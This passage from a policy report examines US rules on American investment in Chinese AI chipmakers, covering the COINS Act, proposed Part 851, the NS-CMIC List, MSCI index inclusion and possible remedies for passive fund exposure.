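The exception applies only to the outbound program. A separate rule still bans buying shares in companies on the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies (NS-CMIC) List, which covers those that the US government connects with China's defence or surveillance-technology sectors. Treasury's sanctions office runs the list under an executive order that Biden signed in June 2021.

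The ban also covers securities designed to give exposure to a named company's shares, so it extends to funds that hold them. It applies even when the seller is another investor and the company receives nothing.

The June 2021 order named 59 companies, including SMIC. Neither that order nor the additions of December 2021 included Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads or MetaX. An American can therefore buy Cambricon's shares in Shanghai but not SMIC's, although both companies are on the Entity List. Treasury can add companies to the order's list or remove them at any time, so a buyer has to check it on the day of the trade.

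The ban applies only to companies named on the list, so it can miss others with close ties to them. Treasury added the supercomputer maker Sugon to the list in December 2021. In 2025 Sugon owned more than a quarter of Hygon, but the ban on Sugon's shares did not extend to Hygon's.

The U.S. Treasury cited this kind of weakness when it refused to draw up a list of companies for the outbound program, arguing that a list would need frequent changes, probably leave some companies out, and encourage companies to restructure to escape it. These are good reasons for a venture capital firm to investigate each company it wants to buy into. They are less convincing for a fund that trades thousands of shares a day, because software can check every order against a list of names but can't easily establish what each company's fastest chip does.

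### Listed securities under the COINS Act and Part 851

The COINS Act keeps the exemption. Skadden says the Act largely retains the existing exceptions, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that it also adds new ones, including for very small investments and for underwriting. Because Congress has now written the treatment of listed securities into law, Treasury would probably find it harder to abolish the exemption by regulation alone.

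The Act also separately allows the president to sanction Chinese companies that knowingly have "significant operations" (a phrase quoted by Latham & Watkins) in the defence or surveillance-technology sectors. If the president used this power to block all dealings with a listed chipmaker, the outbound program's exception would not protect an American who bought its shares.

The proposed Part 851 appears not to restrict purchases made on an exchange. The U.S. Treasury says the proposal incorporates "certain definitions and concepts from the current regulations" where the Act allows. The exclusion for stock purchases that Wiseman and Tang report would apply to purchases of any size, unlike the exemption for investments of up to $50,000.

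Adding the 1260H List to Part 851 would not by itself stop Americans from buying the listed shares of companies on that list, because those purchases are exempt and therefore neither notifiable nor prohibited.

Limited partners would see a bigger change. A fund's promise to avoid prohibited and notifiable deals would have to cover biotechnology and every developer of an AI system. Funds whose contracts refer only to Part 850 may have to amend those contracts before taking new American money.

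The December 2025 guidance interprets Part 850, so it does not automatically apply to the new rule, Part 851. Investors will presumably rely on the same answers where the wording stays the same. But Treasury could remove the doubt by writing its positions on settlement, fungible shares and director nominations into Part 851, and it could decide how to treat locked-up shares at the same time.

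## Index inclusion and the dispute over passive exposure

American funds can buy shares in any listed chipmaker that is not on the NS-CMIC List, so their holdings depend largely on the companies that compile indexes, the most important of which is MSCI. Eastmoney's *MSCI中国指数11月底调整 纳入中际旭创H股等3只个股* (2026) explains that the MSCI China Index is part of MSCI's Emerging Markets Index, so a share added to the China index joins both and attracts a large amount of passive money.

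### How a STAR share enters the index

MSCI reviews its indexes four times a year. In its October rulebook, MSCI (2026) sets these main tests for a STAR share:

- **Size:** the company's total value must reach a cut-off, which MSCI aims to keep between $4.07 billion and $9.36 billion for large and mid-sized companies in emerging markets. The shares available to foreigners must be worth at least half the cut-off.
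- **Liquidity:** a year's trading, at the recent pace, must equal at least 15% of the value of those available shares. The share must also trade on at least 80% of days.
- **Free float:** at least 15% of the company's shares must normally be available to foreign investors. Free float leaves out the stakes of founders, governments and other strategic owners.
- **Access:** the share must be eligible for northbound Stock Connect, and foreigners must not already hold more than 25.5% of the company.
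- **Trading history:** the share must have traded for three months, unless the flotation was very large.

MSCI also waits until the next review to consider adding shares that have risen extremely fast. A share fails this screen if, for example, it has beaten the average for its sector in China by 100 percentage points within four weeks.

The exception for very large IPOs let CXMT into the China All Shares Index within weeks of its listing. Caixin reported that its free float was 6.7%, which is less than half the usual minimum. The All Shares Index is separate from MSCI China, which CXMT did not join at the August or November review.

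### How much of the company counts

MSCI bases an A-share's index weight on its free float or the 30% legal limit on foreign ownership, whichever is lower, and then counts only a fraction of that figure. It raised this fraction from 15% to 20% in November 2019, according to Caixin's *MSCI Increases Weighting of China A Shares in Indexes to 20%* (2019), and no further increase appears to have followed.

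Suppose a chipmaker is worth 400 billion yuan and 60% of its shares trade freely. The 30% limit on foreign ownership is lower than that, so MSCI starts from 120 billion yuan and counts 20% of it, or 24 billion. In an index worth 20 trillion yuan, the company has a weight of 0.12%, and a $10 billion fund that copies the index buys $12 million of its shares. Using the 60% free float instead of the 30% limit would double both the weight and the purchase.

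If MSCI counted A-shares in full, the company would enter the index at 120 billion yuan, five times as much. The fund's holding would grow less than fivefold, because every other A-share would gain weight too. If A-shares made up 3 trillion of the original 20 trillion yuan, they would rise to 15 trillion and the whole index to 32 trillion. The company's weight would be about 0.38%, and the fund would hold about $38 million of its shares.

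In 2019, MSCI announced that it would raise this fraction from 5% to 20%, a change that could have drawn more than $80 billion of new foreign money into mainland shares, according to Campos and Shen in *MSCI to quadruple weighting of China A-shares in its global benchmarks*.

### Which AI chipmakers are in

Cambricon was the ninth-largest member of the MSCI China A Inclusion Index on 30 October 2026, with a weight of 1.31% (MSCI, 2026). This index tracks the A-shares that MSCI includes in its Emerging Markets Index. The MSCI factsheet values Cambricon's available shares at $24.93 billion, about 30% of the company's total value, which suggests that the foreign ownership limit determines the figure.

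Cambricon's weight in the indexes that most funds track is far smaller. After the 2019 increase, A-shares made up 12.1% of MSCI China and 4.1% of the Emerging Markets Index. If those proportions still held, Cambricon would be about 0.16% of MSCI China and 0.05% of the Emerging Markets Index, and a $10 billion American ETF tracking the latter would own about $5 million of Cambricon. The proportions have surely changed since 2019, so these figures are rough estimates.

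| Company | MSCI China | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | In | Large and heavily traded |
| Hygon | Probably in | Its 434.7 billion yuan value is far above the cut-off |
| Moore Threads | Probably out | Too few tradable shares |
| MetaX | Probably out | Listed only in December 2025, and not added in August or November |
| SMIC | Out | On the NS-CMIC List |

Moore Threads is large enough for MSCI to include, but only 11.9% of its shares were tradable after the September lock-up expired. MSCI can admit a company with less than 15% of its shares available if those shares are worth 1.8 times the normal minimum, which is $3.7 billion or more. Moore Threads' tradable shares were worth less than $3 billion at the mid-September price. The release of locked-up shares due on 7 December would make about half of the company tradable. Moore Threads could then qualify at the February 2027 review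 if MSCI counts enough of the released shares as free float.

### The reviews of 2026

Many companies in the chip supply chain joined the MSCI China index during 2026, but the best-known AI chip designers were not among them. Finet (2026) reported that the 37 companies added in February included the STAR-listed firms Anji, which makes chip materials, and Biwin Storage, which makes memory products.

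In August, MSCI added 33 companies to its China Index and removed 32. Of the additions, 31 were A-shares, most of them in semiconductor equipment, materials and electronics manufacturing, according to China Economic Review's *MSCI adds AI, semiconductor stocks to China Index, removes solar names* (2026). Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX are not among the additions or deletions on MSCI's official list (2026).

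Zhipu, an AI developer listed in Hong Kong, was also added in August. Under the proposed Part 851, an American venture capital firm could not invest in any Chinese AI developer, but an American index fund would still routinely buy Zhipu's shares.

In November, by contrast, removals outnumbered additions by 38 to 3, and 22 of the removals were A-shares. TMTPost's *MSCI中国指数季度调整生效，新纳入华电新能、云南锗业、中际旭创* names 20 of the removed A-shares. None is an AI chipmaker, but one is QuantumCTek, a STAR-listed quantum communications company. An ordinary index review therefore led index funds to sell a company in one of the sectors the outbound program covers, without any action by Washington.

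These reviews change only a small part of a fund. MSCI (2026) calculated that a fund tracking its broadest emerging-markets index would replace 1.1% of its holdings in August. A $10 billion fund would buy $110 million of shares across all emerging markets and sell the same amount.

### The argument in Washington

In August 2023 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the heads of MSCI and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. They argued that Americans were "unwittingly funding" companies that build weapons for China's military, as National Review's *House Committee* (2023) reported. The committee said BlackRock had invested more than $429 million in blacklisted Chinese companies.

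The House Select Committee on the CCP then looked at the rest of the industry. In April 2024 it reported in *American Financial Institutions Funneled Billions into PRC Companies Fueling the CCP's Military* that index providers and asset managers had facilitated more than $6.5 billion of investment in 63 Chinese companies that the US government had blacklisted or flagged, an average of about $103 million per company. The companies were on several lists, for reasons that included human rights abuses as well as military work, so the total does not measure investment in AI chips.

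The committee did not accuse the firms of breaking the law, as XM's *US firms facilitated investments into blacklisted Chinese companies, says House probe* notes. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Financial Firms Backed Blacklisted Chinese Entities, House Panel Says* (2024), BlackRock replied that the report confirmed its compliance, that the matter affected the whole industry, and that Congress and the administration should write clear rules. Congress was then split over whether to sanction named companies or restrict whole sectors.

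President Donald Trump's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum, raised the possibility of broader restrictions on investment, including investment in publicly traded securities. It mentioned pension funds and university endowments as sources of the money.

However, the COINS Act kept the exemption ten months later. John Moolenaar, who now chairs the committee, welcomed the Act as a way to stop American retirees' money from building up China's military, according to Kharon. But the Act still lets index funds buy shares in Chinese chipmakers, and retirees are much more likely to own those shares through an index fund than through a venture capital firm.

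The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents American fund managers, had asked Treasury to keep the exemptions for listed securities and registered funds. In its letter, the ICI argued that listed securities are unlikely to threaten national security and that Treasury can already use the NS-CMIC List for those that do, according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*. The ICI also warned that without the fund exemption, millions of small savers would have to investigate the companies their funds own. The ICI has an interest in the outcome because its members earn fees from these funds, but its point about savers is sound, since they are in no position to find out how fast Cambricon's chips are.

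### Does an index fund's purchase help a chipmaker?

The argument for restriction assumes that index funds' automatic buying raises a chipmaker's share price, making it cheaper for the company to raise money and reward its staff. It also assumes that the company then makes better chips, some of which have military uses. A US ban would work only if other buyers did not replace the lost demand.

Index inclusion clearly leads to automatic buying, but the amounts are small. According to Eastmoney, funds usually trade just before the close on the day a change takes effect, to track the index as closely as possible, and trading in the most affected shares often jumps then. At the rough weight given above, $100 billion of funds tracking the Emerging Markets Index would own about $54 million of Cambricon. Northbound investors traded roughly ten times that amount of its shares on 22 June 2026 alone.

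A fund that must buy a share at any price should push the price up a little. In the United States, this effect has mostly disappeared. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022) that a share's average gain from joining the S&P 500 fell from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s. The investment bank CICC expects MSCI's routine reviews to affect individual shares more than the market as a whole.

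The effect of index inclusion on share prices could be larger on the STAR Market, where a newly listed company may have few tradable shares. It is also easy to overestimate, because companies tend to qualify for an index after their shares have risen. Much of a chipmaker's gain before it joins may have led to its inclusion rather than resulted from it.

When an index fund buys a chipmaker's shares on the exchange, the money goes to the seller. The chipmaker itself raises more money only if it later issues shares at a higher price. If inclusion raises its share price by 1%, a sale of new shares that would otherwise have raised 10 billion yuan brings in an extra 100 million yuan, about 1% of Cambricon's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The higher share price also makes employees' shares more valuable, which may help the company keep its engineers.

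Companies get this benefit when they issue new shares, as Moore Threads and MetaX plan to do in Hong Kong, but it is close to zero for a company that doesn't need new capital.

Extra money helps a chipmaker develop better chips faster only if the company was short of money. The leading Chinese chipmakers' shareholders include state-backed funds, which invest for strategic reasons as well as profit. A passive fund also brings no contacts or advice. An index fund's purchase therefore seems likely to make the least difference to these leading companies, which the US government considers the most important.

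A ban would force American funds to sell their shares, but other investors would buy them. Mainland mutual funds, for example, made net purchases of Hygon stock in the first half of 2026 that far exceeded what index funds would probably hold in a company its size. If domestic buyers took over the American holdings at nearly the same price, Hygon's cost of capital would hardly change.

SMIC is the closest thing to a test of whether a US investment ban cuts a chipmaker off from the stock market. The US government has barred Americans from buying its shares for more than five years, and MSCI deleted the companies under the ban from its global indexes in 2021. SMIC was still able to use 40.6 billion yuan of new shares as payment in June 2026, so the ban plainly did not cut it off. The ban may have made its capital more expensive, but one company's experience isn't enough to tell what its share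 price would have been otherwise.

This evidence only weakly supports the claim that passive American money speeds up Chinese chip development. A better argument for restricting passive investment is that it would make US policy consistent. Washington bars a venture capital firm from investing in Cambricon because of what the company does, but a teacher's pension can own part of it without the teacher knowing.

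### What a restriction would cost savers

Supporters of restrictions also argue that they would protect savers. Coalition for Prosperous America's *CPA Report Details How BlackRock And MSCI Funnel Billions* criticises asset managers for keeping these holdings despite the risks to their clients. US sanctions could force funds to sell at a bad time, and a conflict could prevent them from selling.

Past returns do not suggest that savers would have lost much without A-shares. According to MSCI, $100 invested in the A Inclusion Index at the end of August 2017 had grown to about $127 by the end of October 2026, including dividends, compared with about $283 for MSCI's index of shares worldwide. A-shares did far better in 2020, however, returning 43% against 17% for the worldwide index.

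Leaving out only the AI chipmakers would matter much less. If Cambricon makes up 0.05% of a fund and its price doubles, an investor who doesn't own it misses a gain of 0.05%. Cambricon's small weight limits both how much an index fund helps the company and how much a ban on its shares would cost the fund's investors.

### The possible remedies

The House committee's main proposal was that Congress prohibit investment in companies on the key US sanctions and red-flag lists, along with their subsidiaries, affiliates and parent companies, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *House Committee Releases Report on Index Providers and Asset Mangers Investment* (2024). Including affiliates would cover companies such as Hygon, in which the sanctioned company Sugon had a large stake.

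Treasury could achieve much of this without a new law by adding chipmakers to the NS-CMIC List. Index funds already have a way to comply, because MSCI gives companies under that ban zero weight in its standard global indexes and offers separate versions that keep them. A London fund that tracks a standard index has to sell too, even though no British law requires it. A US ban can therefore cause non-American investors to sell, which makes it somewhat harder for other foreign buyers to replace American ones.

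A list also needs frequent updates. Eastmoney carried news in November 2026 that the drug-services company WuXi AppTec had come off the 1260H List. If that list had barred investment, index funds would have had to sell its shares and later buy them back, and savers would have paid for both trades. Affiliates would add to the difficulty because someone would have to identify them. Kharon notes that the COINS Act lets Treasury publish a database of covered companies, and the ICI has asked for a public list. Neither would be exhaustive, so a fund could not assume that a company missing from them was safe to buy.

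A cheaper option would be for Congress to ask funds for a yearly statement of how much they hold in companies on each US list, similar to the House committee's proposal that American public companies disclose their risks from China. Funds already publish their holdings, but few savers would compare thousands of names with the Entity List. A statement would have little effect on a chipmaker's finances, but it would address the complaint that Americans own these companies without knowing it.

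MSCI could also choose to exclude companies on the Entity List, which would remove Cambricon and Hygon. It has little reason to do so while Americans can legally buy them, because clients want an index that represents the market. By excluding them, a private company would also be making a foreign policy decision that Congress has so far avoided.

Savers who object to these holdings can, without any government action, choose an emerging-markets fund that excludes China. But Cambricon is only 1.31% of the A-share index, and they would also give up the banks, drinks companies and battery makers that make up much of the rest.

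Only the sale of new shares raises money for the company, but none of these remedies treats new shares differently from existing ones. If the purpose is to stop Americans from financing Chinese AI chips, Treasury would have a stronger reason to restrict the follow-on offerings that it now exempts than to make index funds sell shares they already own.
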